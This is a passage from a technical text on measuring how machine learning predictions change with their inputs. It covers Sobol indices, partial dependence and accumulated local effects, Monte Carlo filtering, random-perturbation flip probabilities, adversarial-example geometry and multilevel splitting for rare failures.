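To find $S_i$, we average the output over all the other inputs at each value of $X_i$ and measure how much this average varies. To find $S_{Ti}$, we fix all the other inputs, measure how much the output varies as $X_i$ changes, and average this variation over the values of the other inputs. The total index $S_{Ti}$ includes every interaction that involves $X_i$.

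For $x_1 x_2$, the average output at any fixed $x_1$ is $x_1 \times 0 = 0$. This average does not vary, so $S_1 = 0$, and by symmetry $S_2 = 0$. If we fix $x_2$ instead, the variance of the output over $x_1$ is $x_2^2/3$. The average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3, so the average variance is 1/9, which is the whole variance of the output. So $S_{T1} = 1$, and by symmetry $S_{T2} = 1$. The totals add up to 2 because both count the same interaction.

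Estimating these indices by brute force is expensive. With 1,000 values of one input and 1,000 runs at each, a single first-order index takes a million runs. Saltelli's design, which Saltelli and colleagues recommend, is much cheaper:

1. Draw two independent tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $m$ columns.
2. For each input $i$, make a table $C_i$ by copying $B$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $A$.
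3. Run the model on every row of $A$, $B$ and all the tables $C_i$, which takes $N(m+2)$ runs.
4. Estimate the indices from the outputs $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_{C_i}$:

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j y_A^{(j)} y_{C_i}^{(j)} - f_0^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (y_A^{(j)})^2 - f_0^2}, \qquad S_{Ti} \approx 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j y_B^{(j)} y_{C_i}^{(j)} - f_0^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (y_A^{(j)})^2 - f_0^2}$$

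Here $f_0$ is the average of $y_A$. Corresponding rows of $A$ and $C_i$ share only the value of input $i$. If that input alone tends to make the output high or low, their two outputs rise and fall together and the average product is large. Corresponding rows of $B$ and $C_i$ share the values of all inputs except $i$, so a weak correlation between their outputs means input $i$ matters a lot.

With 15 inputs and $N = 1{,}000$, the design takes 17,000 runs. When that is too many, analysts often train a faster substitute model on fewer runs and compute the indices from it. *ML-AMPSIT* (Di Santo, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for a weather model. The tool offers seven machine learning methods, training each on 70 per cent of the runs and testing it on the other 30 per cent. It then computes Sobol indices with two of them, Gaussian process regression and Bayesian ridge regression.

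The choice of substitute affects which effects the analysis can detect. In its standard form, Bayesian ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs, which has no interactions, so its total indices always equal its first-order ones. If it were trained on $x_1 x_2$, it would capture almost none of the variation. Gaussian process regression can represent the product, but its usual versions fit smooth surfaces and blur jumps. When the model under test is a fast machine learning model, running it directly is safer.

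### Averaged and individual curves

A partial dependence curve shows where along an input's range the output changes, which a single-number index does not show. For each point on the curve, the analyst takes $n$ real rows, sets one input to the same value in all of them, runs the model on each row and averages the $n$ predictions. A curve with $g$ points therefore takes $ng$ runs. Hall's average predictions for the credit model, with every customer one month late and then two months late, are two such points.

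Scholbeck and colleagues point out that this is closely related to the variance decomposition. They trace the decomposition to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 and describe partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, as a later redevelopment of the same approach for machine learning. With independent inputs, the partial dependence curve is

$$PD_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_i, X_{\sim i})] = f_0 + f_i(x_i),$$

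so the first-order index is simply the variance of this curve divided by the variance of the output. A flat curve means an index of zero.

The same relation holds for pairs. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine learning package, describes how to isolate an interaction by computing partial dependence for two inputs together and subtracting the curves for each input alone. For $x_1 x_2$, the one-input curves are flat at zero, so subtracting them leaves the whole function. With 23 inputs there are 253 pairs, and checking them all could still miss an interaction among three inputs.

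Individual conditional expectation plots show the same predictions before averaging, with one curve for each row, and need no extra model runs. In the example, rows with $x_2 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = -0.8$ give lines with slopes 0.8 and −0.8, which cross at zero and have a flat average.

We get the total index $S_{Ti}$ from these individual curves by measuring the variance along each one, averaging over the rows and dividing by the variance of the output (again for independent inputs). The total index therefore describes how much a typical individual curve varies, while the first-order index describes how much the average curve varies. When the total index is much larger, averaging has removed much of the input's effect from the partial dependence plot, and the analyst should look at the individual curves.

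Accumulated local effects use smaller changes. The analyst divides an input's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of real rows. For each row, she runs the model with the input at the lower end of its interval and again at the upper end, leaving everything else alone. She averages the differences within each interval and adds these averages up from left to right. This takes $2n$ runs per input. As the intervals shrink, the result for a smooth model approaches

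$$ALE_i(x) = \int_{\min}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \,\middle|\, X_i = z\right] dz - \text{constant}.$$

With independent inputs, this curve is also flat for $x_1 x_2$. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the real data, the model's predictions for real rows are $x_1^2$, which falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 as $x_1$ increases. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is still flat, because it combines every value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$. The accumulated local effects curve for $x_1$ is $x_1^2/2$ minus a constant. It has the right shape but half the height, because the other half of the effect is in the curve for $x_2$.

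All these plots can miss a glitch if the grid is too coarse. The glitch in the breast cancer model is only 0.0032 wide, on an input that runs from 0 to about 0.2 in the data. A plot with 20 evenly spaced values would have gaps of about 0.01, so the whole glitch could fall between two values.

### Monte Carlo filtering

Each of the methods so far starts from an input and measures its effect. Monte Carlo filtering starts from an outcome and works back to the inputs, which makes it the closest of them to a search for swings. The analyst draws $N$ random rows, runs the model on each and splits the runs into two groups by a rule, such as whether the score is above a threshold. She then compares how each input is distributed in the two groups. The usual measure is the Smirnov statistic,

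$$d_i = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of each group in which input $i$ is at most $x$. A value near 0 means that the input does not separate the groups, and a value of 1 means that it separates them completely.

Saltelli and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of two normally distributed inputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. They drew 1,000 rows and split them by whether the sum was positive. The Smirnov statistic was 0.23 for the narrower input and 0.79 for the wider one, which usually determines the sign of the sum.

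The test fails on a product such as $x_1 x_2$. If we split the runs by whether the output is positive, the positive group contains the rows in which both inputs have the same sign. In both groups, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each still spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the statistic is 0 for both inputs. Saltelli and colleagues tried nearly the same example with normal inputs and got 0.05 and 0.04, no more than chance would produce. But they found a correlation of 0.59 between the inputs within the positive group, and a plot of the pairs made the pattern obvious. They recommend checking such correlations, but add that these often miss more complicated interactions.

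The splitting rule also matters. If we split the runs of $x_1 x_2$ at 0.5 instead of 0, about 7.7 per cent fall into the high group. Neither input can be between −0.5 and 0.5 in that group, and the statistic rises to 0.29 for both inputs.

To look for swings, the analyst can apply the rule to a change in prediction, since Scholbeck and colleagues note that the output under study does not have to be the model's output. She can run the model on pairs of rows that differ by a small step, group the pairs with a large change, and see which inputs are distributed differently in that group than in the rest. In the graduate admissions model with a single cut-off at a grade of 8.65, if grades are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and each step adds 0.1, one pair in a hundred changes its decision. All of these pairs start between 8.55 and 8.65. The Smirnov statistic for the grade is 0.86, and the distribution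 of grades within the group shows where the cut-off is. The analyst still has to judge whether the programme intended that cut-off.

The target group in Monte Carlo filtering may be very small. Saltelli and colleagues report that in models with more than 20 inputs, it often contains barely 5 per cent of the runs, which leaves the test with little statistical power. A thousand pairs from the admissions model would give only about ten changed decisions. Monte Carlo filtering can describe where swings occur once there are enough of them to compare, but it does not steer the sampling towards them.

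For a model with 23 inputs, such as the credit model, typical settings give these costs:

| Method and settings | Runs | Total for 23 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, one step each | $m+1$ | 24 |
| Morris, 20 paths | $r(m+1)$ | 480 |
| Squared derivatives by finite differences, 20 points | $r(m+1)$ | 480 |
| Monte Carlo filtering, 1,000 rows | $N$ | 1,000 |
| Sobol indices, 1,000 base rows | $N(m+2)$ | 25,000 |
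| Accumulated local effects, 1,000 rows | $2mn$ | 46,000 |
| Partial dependence and individual curves, 1,000 rows and 20 values | $mng$ | 460,000 |

### Dependent inputs and impossible rows

Sobol indices assume independent inputs, and partial dependence combines values as if they were independent, but real inputs rarely are. When Hall set every customer's latest repayment status to two months late, some may have been up to date one month earlier, and nobody can fall two months behind in a month. His average includes the model's predictions for any such impossible customers. Razavi and colleagues warn that ignoring correlations can bias the results of a sensitivity analysis or even make them false. Dependent inputs can also make the terms of the Sobol decomposition correlated, and then their variances no longer add up to the total variance.

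Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing elementary effects or derivatives only where the training data are dense. They see some justification for including sparse regions, since the model does make predictions there, but doubt the value of explaining a model where it does not reflect anything real. Their suggestion is a sensible default for finding unstable predictions, with a separate search of sparse regions if clerical errors or attackers could produce such rows.

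Other replies change the measure of importance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proposes a rule from game theory for sharing the variance among inputs, which still works when they are dependent. It would give each input of $x_1 x_2$ half the variance. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) avoids artificial rows by using cohort Shapley, a measure that compares the average predictions for groups of real rows that resemble the case of interest. This removes the impossible customers, but it cannot test the model between real rows, where a narrow glitch may lie.

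*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) addresses the case where only a fixed sample of observations is available. It trains a machine learning model on the sample, estimates first-order Sobol indices from the model, and adds a second index that measures how much predictive performance depends on having each input available. The second index is useful because the first-order index would be zero for both inputs of $x_1 x_2$. However, both indices describe importance across a population, so neither can locate an unstable prediction.

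### Rare swings and averages

Every index in this family is an average over many rows, so a rare swing barely affects it. If a score jumps by 0.5 for one input in 10,000, the jump adds roughly 0.000025 to the variance of the scores. When their standard deviation is 0.2, that is less than a thousandth of the total variance, far below the sampling error of an ordinary Sobol analysis.

Averages can also hide effects that are not rare at all. Borgonovo (2022), in *Mind the Assumptions*, analyses a century-old formula for how many units a business should order at a time:

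$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{240MS}{C}}$$

In this analysis, monthly demand $M$ ranges from 2,000 to 7,000, the cost $S$ of placing an order from 2 to 5, and the unit price $C$ from 50 to 100. The first-order indices add up to 0.99, so interactions seem negligible.

Borgonovo then moves all three inputs from the bottom of their ranges to the top, which raises the order from about 139 units to 290. Part of this change comes from interactions, which can be calculated from the formula. Raising demand alone adds 121 units and raising the ordering cost alone adds 81, but raising both adds 271, which is 70 more than the sum. Interactions with the price are negative. He concludes that the importance of interactions depends on the scale of the change. An index of 0.01 is correct for the whole range, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the formula behaves when all the inputs are at the ends of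 their ranges.

Keeping the individual results partly remedies this. The largest elementary effect and the steepest individual curve require no further model runs, and either can point to a row worth checking. Razavi and colleagues also describe variogram methods, which measure how the variance of the change in output depends on the size of the step. These methods make the step size explicit but still average over the input space. None of these summaries can reveal an unstable region that no run has sampled, and adding random noise around a single input has the same limit.

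### The choice of input ranges

The analyst also chooses the range and distribution of every input, and a different choice can change the ranking. Saltelli and colleagues studied the early spread of an infection in a village of 1,000 people. The growth rate is $1000\gamma k - r - \delta$, where $\gamma$ is the chance of infection at each contact, $k$ measures how often people meet, and $r$ and $\delta$ are the recovery and death rates. They estimated the Sobol indices with 7,680 runs and repeated the analysis for two sets of restrictions on contact, changing only the distribution of $k$. The exact values below come from the formula for the variance of a product.

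| Average of $k$ | Infection chance, estimated | Infection chance, exact | Contact, estimated | Contact, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

According to the estimates, the infection chance mattered most before the restrictions and contact mattered most afterwards. The exact values show that contact already mattered slightly more before the restrictions, so sampling error produced the reversal. The large gap afterwards is real, and it came entirely from the new distribution. Contact became more important even though its range shrank, because an input's influence on a product depends on its spread relative to its average, and the restrictions reduced contact's average proportionally more than its spread.

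Saltelli and colleagues treat this dependence as a strength, since an index ought to reflect how much an input really varies. Their argument works well when the analyst knows the distribution, but poorly when she samples evenly between the smallest and largest values in the data. In Hall's search of the credit model, the latest payment ran to over 500,000 dollars. If an analyst sampled that range evenly, at least 99 per cent of her simulated customers would have paid more than 5,000 dollars, compared with about a quarter of the real ones. Her indices would then barely reflect how the model responds to the small payments that most customers make. Drawing the payments from the real records would fix this, but it would leave the rare large payments almost untested.

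## Random perturbation and the probability of a swing

In a random perturbation test, the analyst takes one row or image, makes many copies with small random changes, runs the model on each copy and counts how often the decision reverses. This gives an estimate of the flip probability $P$. The test needs only the model's predictions, so it works equally well on a tree ensemble, a neural network or a scoring service on someone else's computer. However, it cannot distinguish a very small $P$ from zero, and for an input with thousands of numbers $P$ can be very small even when the decision boundary is close.

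### Counting flips

If $k$ of $N$ independent draws reverse the decision, the estimate of $P$ is $\hat p = k/N$, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

With 20 flips in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.011 to 0.029. Halving the width takes four times as many draws. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so for a given $P$, 1,000 draws are as precise for an image of 150,528 numbers as for a customer described by 23.

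The formula fails when no draw reverses the decision, because the interval then has zero width. A direct argument works better. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $N$ draws is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 draws without a flip, the analyst can rule out probabilities above 0.003, in the sense that any larger value would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. Showing that $P$ is below one in a million takes three million clean draws, and the same arithmetic applies to rare outputs of a language model.

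A clean result can be correct but not very useful. If a thousand draws miss the swing next to applicant one in the earlier example, the analyst correctly reports that $P$ is at most 0.003, since $P$ is 0.001, but does not learn that the swing exists.

The bound also applies only to an input chosen in advance. Suppose the analyst makes 1,000 draws for each of the 9,054 customers in Hall's test set. Even if every customer had a flip probability of 0.003, about 450 would show no flips, so she could not conclude that those customers were safer than the rest.

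She could instead make a single draw for each customer. If no prediction flipped, that would limit the average flip probability to about 0.0003. The average would also be about 0.0003 if one customer in 3,000 flipped at every draw and the others never did. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also work at the population level. They call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with at least a stated probability on inputs drawn from their real distribution. Later authors also use the term for a single input, where it means that $P$ is small.

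### Noise near a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, work out how likely random noise is to cross a boundary in the simplest case. An input with $n$ numbers lies at a distance $\epsilon$ from a flat decision boundary. The analyst draws perturbed copies evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it, with $\delta$ larger than $\epsilon$. (Here $\delta$ is a length, not a single perturbation.) The copies that cross the boundary fill a cap, the slice of the ball on the far side. The probability of crossing is the volume of the cap divided by the volume of the ball, and three steps give an upper limit for it:

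1. The boundary cuts the ball in a flat disc. By Pythagoras' theorem, the disc has radius $\sqrt{\delta^2 - \epsilon^2}$.
2. Place a smaller ball of that radius at the centre of the disc. The cap fits entirely inside the half of the smaller ball that lies beyond the boundary.
3. The volume of a ball in $n$ dimensions is proportional to the $n$th power of its radius. Dividing half the smaller ball by the whole of the larger one gives

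$$\Pr(\text{crossing}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

When the noise has five times the radius needed to reach the boundary, the term in brackets is 0.96, and the exponent has a very large effect. The table also gives the exact volume of the cap and the amount of noise at which one draw in a hundred crosses the boundary.

| Inputs | Upper bound at $\delta = 5\epsilon$ | Exact value at $\delta = 5\epsilon$ | $\delta/\epsilon$ for 1 crossing in 100 |
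|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 784 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 12 |
| 3,072 | $3 \times 10^{-28}$ | $2 \times 10^{-29}$ | 24 |
| 150,528 | $2 \times 10^{-1335}$ | $2 \times 10^{-1337}$ | 167 |

The component of a random step toward the boundary has a standard deviation of about $\delta/\sqrt{n+2}$. With 23 inputs and $\delta = 5\epsilon$, this equals $\epsilon$, the distance to the boundary, so a fair share of the draws cross it. With 3,072 inputs the standard deviation is $0.09\epsilon$, and a draw has to be 11 standard deviations from the mean to cross.

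For a model with 23 inputs on comparable scales, thirty random draws would almost certainly find a flat decision boundary that is a fifth of the noise radius from the original input. If the input were a small colour image, no feasible number of draws would find a boundary at that relative distance.

A search over few inputs can still be hard, though, because the region where the decision changes may be much smaller than the whole region beyond a flat boundary. The canyon in the breast cancer model is less than 0.0032 wide. If the draws spread the mean concave points evenly over a range of 0.04 around it, at most 8 per cent fall inside. The other 21 inputs also have to stay on the same side of the model's thresholds. If each does so 80 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all 21 do so in fewer than 1 per cent of the draws. Fewer than one draw in a thousand would then show this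 glitch.

High dimension alone does not hide a nearby decision boundary from random tests. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes of data that fill the two halves of an $n$-dimensional ball, with the decision boundary along the flat face between them. When $n$ is large, most points lie very close to that face, typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of it. Random noise of radius $\delta$ also moves a point towards the face by about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so the flip probability settles at a fixed value as $n$ grows, about one in four when the noise has the same radius as the ball. If a gap of fixed width separates the two halves, random flips disappear as $n$ grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that this gap hides the nearby boundary from random tests. A model whose boundary lies a small distance from the data can therefore pass a noise test and still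 have an adversarial example just beyond that distance.

### Random noise on trained image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues then tested trained networks on several collections of images, including CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. They trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. For each correctly classified image, they used the gradient to find the direction in which the training penalty rises fastest, then tried 256 step lengths in that direction to find the shortest that changed the class. They called this length $\epsilon$, perturbed the image with 2,000 random draws from a ball of radius $\epsilon$, $2\epsilon$, $5\epsilon$ or $10\epsilon$, and recorded whether any draw changed the class.

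For CIFAR-10, 89.96 per cent of the correctly classified test images had an adversarial example. Of those images, only 2.57 per cent changed class under any of the 2,000 random perturbations five times as long as the adversarial one. Both figures are medians over nine pairs of classes. Over all 45 pairs, the share that changed class under random perturbation ranges from 0.10 per cent for frogs and horses to 16.57 per cent for aeroplanes and trucks.

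The last two columns of the table below are percentages of the images that had an adversarial example. Sutton and colleagues did not report the $5\epsilon$ test for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test images | Numbers per image | Had an adversarial example (%) | Changed by any draw, $5\epsilon$ (%) | Changed by any draw, $10\epsilon$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
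| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1 | – | 1.4 |

The low percentages for ImageNet match the geometric prediction for such large images. The comparison is rough because the data, networks and number of classes also differ between rows.

These percentages overstate the risk from a single draw, because an image counts as changed if even one of its 2,000 copies changes class. In two examples from Sutton and colleagues, noise at $10\epsilon$ changed the class of a cat image in 83 draws and an aeroplane image in 4. The noise was also severe. One draw for the cat changed a pixel value by 1.83, although pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not bring out-of-range values back into range before running the network.

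Still, 2.57 per cent is far more than a flat boundary would produce. By the bound above, the chance that any of 2,000 draws crosses such a boundary at $5\epsilon$ is at most $6 \times 10^{-25}$. One reason for the difference is that the attacks were not the shortest possible. They followed a single direction, so their length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For birds and cats, 0.26 per cent of the attackable test images changed class under random noise no longer than the attack, so those attacks were longer than necessary.

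If the attack found a perturbation about three times longer than necessary, that would be enough to explain a flip at $5\epsilon$. If a flat boundary really lay at $0.3\epsilon$, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of 2,000 draws from a ball of radius $5\epsilon$ would cross it.

The other reason is that real boundaries curve. A boundary that bends around the image can be crossed in many directions, so the crossing region is larger than a single cap. In the extreme case, the image sits in a small pocket of its own class, and almost every draw longer than the pocket's width lands outside it.

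### Estimating the distance from an error rate

Image classifiers do make mistakes in random noise if the noise is strong enough. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the frequency of these mistakes to predict how close the nearest one lies. They add an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the image. The part of this noise that points at a flat boundary has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many inputs there are. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies falls beyond the boundary, the distance to it is

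$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$. For $\mu = 0.01$ this value is −2.33. An error rate of 1 per cent in noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ therefore implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself is much longer. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image.

This is compatible with the finding of Sutton and colleagues that random noise hides nearby errors, because the two results concern different amounts of noise. The length 5.54 is about 24 times 0.23, and 24 is also the ratio in the earlier table at which one draw in a hundred crosses the boundary for an image of 3,072 numbers. At that ratio, the bound of Sutton and colleagues is 3.3 per cent, which is consistent with the actual 1 per cent. The results also agree for smaller noise. When the typical length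 of normal noise is only five times the distance to the boundary, the boundary is 11 standard deviations away, and the formula of Ford and colleagues gives a probability of crossing below $10^{-28}$.

An analyst can use this relation to learn more from the same number of draws by increasing $\sigma$ until about 1 per cent of the copies change class. A few thousand draws measure that rate well, and multiplying $\sigma$ by 2.33 then gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If she keeps the noise small, she will probably see no flips and learn very little about the distance.

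The two printed images from the CIFAR-10 experiment allow a rough check. For the cat, noise of length 19.41 changed the class in 4.15 per cent of draws. A flat boundary with that flip rate would be about 0.61 from the image, but the attack had a length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, noise of length 3.92 changed the class in 0.2 per cent of draws, which would put a flat boundary at about 0.20, and the attack had a length of 0.39. These attacks may therefore have been two or three times longer than necessary, which supports the first explanation for the surplus of random flips.

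Ford and colleagues checked how well real networks follow the flat-boundary formula. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, and ran a gradient search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts.

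The formula can be badly wrong for a single image. In one case, a network labelled a panda photograph "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of copies with added noise of $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.25, and a search for that label found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An estimate based on one wrong label therefore doesn't limit how close errors with other labels can be.

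Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It implies that, among all sets of errors with the same error rate in noise, one with a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy furthest from an error. If the error rate is 1 per cent at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the model. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image may be further from an error.

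The two groups differ about the value of training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it increased both the average distance to the nearest error and the tolerance for noise. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of images with an adversarial example, and that strong noise lowered accuracy considerably. But that share includes every image with an attack of length 5 or less, so it can stay the same while the attacks get longer. They did see longer attacks after training with strong noise, but suspect this was partly because the less accurate networks misclassified images near the boundary, which removed those images from the count.

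### The square-root factor

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves the relation between random and shortest perturbations for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. It defines robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which at most a share $\eta$ of random perturbations of that length change the class. For $\eta$ below 1/12, this radius divided by the adversarial distance lies between

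$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\eta)}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(12\eta)^{1/n}}} .$$

Both limits grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. For images of 2,500 pixels and $\eta = 0.01$, they are about 15 and 34. The normal approximation behind Ford and colleagues' formula gives $\sqrt{2500}/2.33$, or about 21, which is between the two.

An experiment with handwritten digits in the same work fits this closely. A linear classifier that distinguished fours from fives had an average adversarial distance of 0.08 and an average random radius of 0.97, which is about 12 times larger. The images have 784 pixels, and $\sqrt{784}/2.33$ is also about 12. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, built from polynomials of degree two and three, had ratios of 11 and 10, so moderate curvature does not remove the effect.

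In this experiment, the average distance from an image of a four or five to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. For the linear classifier, random noise had to exceed this distance before even one draw in a hundred changed the predicted class.

### Estimating very small probabilities

If $P$ is one in a billion, an analyst who wants to see a hundred flips needs about a hundred billion draws. Researchers have long used other sampling methods for events this rare. Mangal and colleagues first compute a region that is certain to contain all the robustness violations, then use importance sampling, which draws more heavily from that region and corrects for doing so. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that importance sampling works poorly when a model has many inputs, and instead use multilevel splitting, which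 replaces one rare event with a series of common ones.

The method needs a number $s$ that measures how close a perturbed input is to failing. For an applicant whose score is below the threshold, $s$ can be the score minus the threshold, so that the decision reverses when $s$ reaches zero. For an image, it can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

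1. Draw $N$ random perturbations and compute $s$ for each.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of the values of $s$ reach, and discard the perturbations below it.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps. If the original distribution is even over the permitted set, accept a step whenever it stays in that set and keeps $s$ at or above the level. These steps spread the copies over the whole region above the level.
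5. Repeat from step 2 with the new perturbations, until at least a tenth of them reverse the decision.
6. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each completed level and the share that reverse the decision at the end.

If this takes six levels and 30 per cent of the final perturbations reverse the decision, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or three in ten million. The factors are multiplied because each is the probability that a perturbation that has reached one level also reaches the next.

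Webb and colleagues used 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps for each copy, so each level takes about ten million runs of the model. Six levels take 60 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 330 million draws to see a hundred flips. The difference is much larger for rarer events. At a probability of $3 \times 10^{-28}$, as in the upper bound for CIFAR-10, splitting would need 27 levels and about 270 million runs, while plain sampling would need more than $10^{29}$ draws.

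If no permitted perturbation reverses the decision, the levels may keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and return an estimate of zero. This estimate is statistical and does not prove that no such perturbation exists. A positive estimate comes with perturbations that reverse the decision, and anyone can check these by running the model.

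One test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and formal verification had shown that 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of the 172, so by the $3/N$ rule those failures probably have probabilities below $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The network has only six inputs, so these failures must be rare because the regions that contain them are very small. A typical splitting estimate took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

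On larger image networks, including one with about two million parameters, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. The estimates for the rarest failures had no such check. Images with more pixels also needed more random steps at each level, because the copies take longer to spread out.

Webb and colleagues also followed a digit classifier through training designed to make it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The training made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. A test at 0.1 would have shown almost none of this, because the network was already mostly robust to changes of that size before the training began.

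The method depends on $s$ moving toward the threshold before the decision reverses. The known theoretical guarantee for this kind of splitting assumes that $s$ varies continuously, but a tree ensemble's score changes in steps. For applicant one, nearly all the perturbations give the same few scores, none near the threshold, and one in a thousand jumps straight to 0.90. The cutoff for the top tenth would settle at 0.43. Every copy would then be at or above that cutoff, so the running product would stop falling and the procedure would never finish. Yet the first 10,000 draws would have contained about ten flips, so for a model with flat steps the analyst should also count flips directly.

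Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also miss failures that an attacker might find, if those failures lie in a region whose probability is below the chosen minimum.

### Choosing the distribution of perturbations

Recent work treats a small flip probability as a goal in itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness, which lets a model get a small proportion of perturbations wrong, as a standard between average and worst-case performance. Zhang and colleagues describe risk-based training, which draws random perturbations and penalises the model for its statistical risk over them, instead of searching for a bad one as adversarial training does.

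The value of $P$ can be extremely sensitive to the distribution of perturbations. For the flat boundary at a distance of 0.23, the flip probability is 1 per cent when $\sigma = 0.1$, about 12 per cent when $\sigma = 0.2$, and about two in a million when $\sigma = 0.05$. An analyst who knows the noise level only to within a factor of two therefore can't tell whether flips are common or extremely rare. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) provides a conservative estimate of risk for cases where the distribution is unknown.

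How changes to different inputs combine can matter more than their size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* uses an artificial task in which each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter all over, and those with horizontal lines slightly darker. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness while ignoring the direction of the line. With the paper's settings and 2,500 pixels, darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by just over 0.002 reverses the decision.

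Independent noise hardly affects this classifier, because the changes in different pixels mostly cancel in the total. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.043 per pixel, more than 20 times the uniform change, to reverse one decision in a hundred. But a change in lighting affects all the pixels together. If the analyst draws a brightness shift evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 and applies it to the whole image, about 40 per cent of the draws reverse the decision, so she will probably see a flip within the first five.

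## Stress tests with designed scenarios

The designer of a stress test fixes three things before running the model: a condition (darker images), a severity (10 per cent darker) and a pass criterion (at least 99 images in 100 keep their label). An analyst might choose darker images because lighting often changes where cameras are used. A developer who measures accuracy on held-out data fixes only the criterion, and each condition appears as often as it occurs in the sample. In a free search, the developer limits the size of the perturbation and lets the computer pick the change.

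*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a stress test's pass criterion a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove false. The paper describes three kinds of test, which *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) also lists for clinical models. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups of cases, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from another camera. A contrastive test alters individual inputs and checks how each prediction responds. Only contrastive tests directly measure how much a prediction swings, because the other two compare averages over different cases.

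### A credit model in a recession

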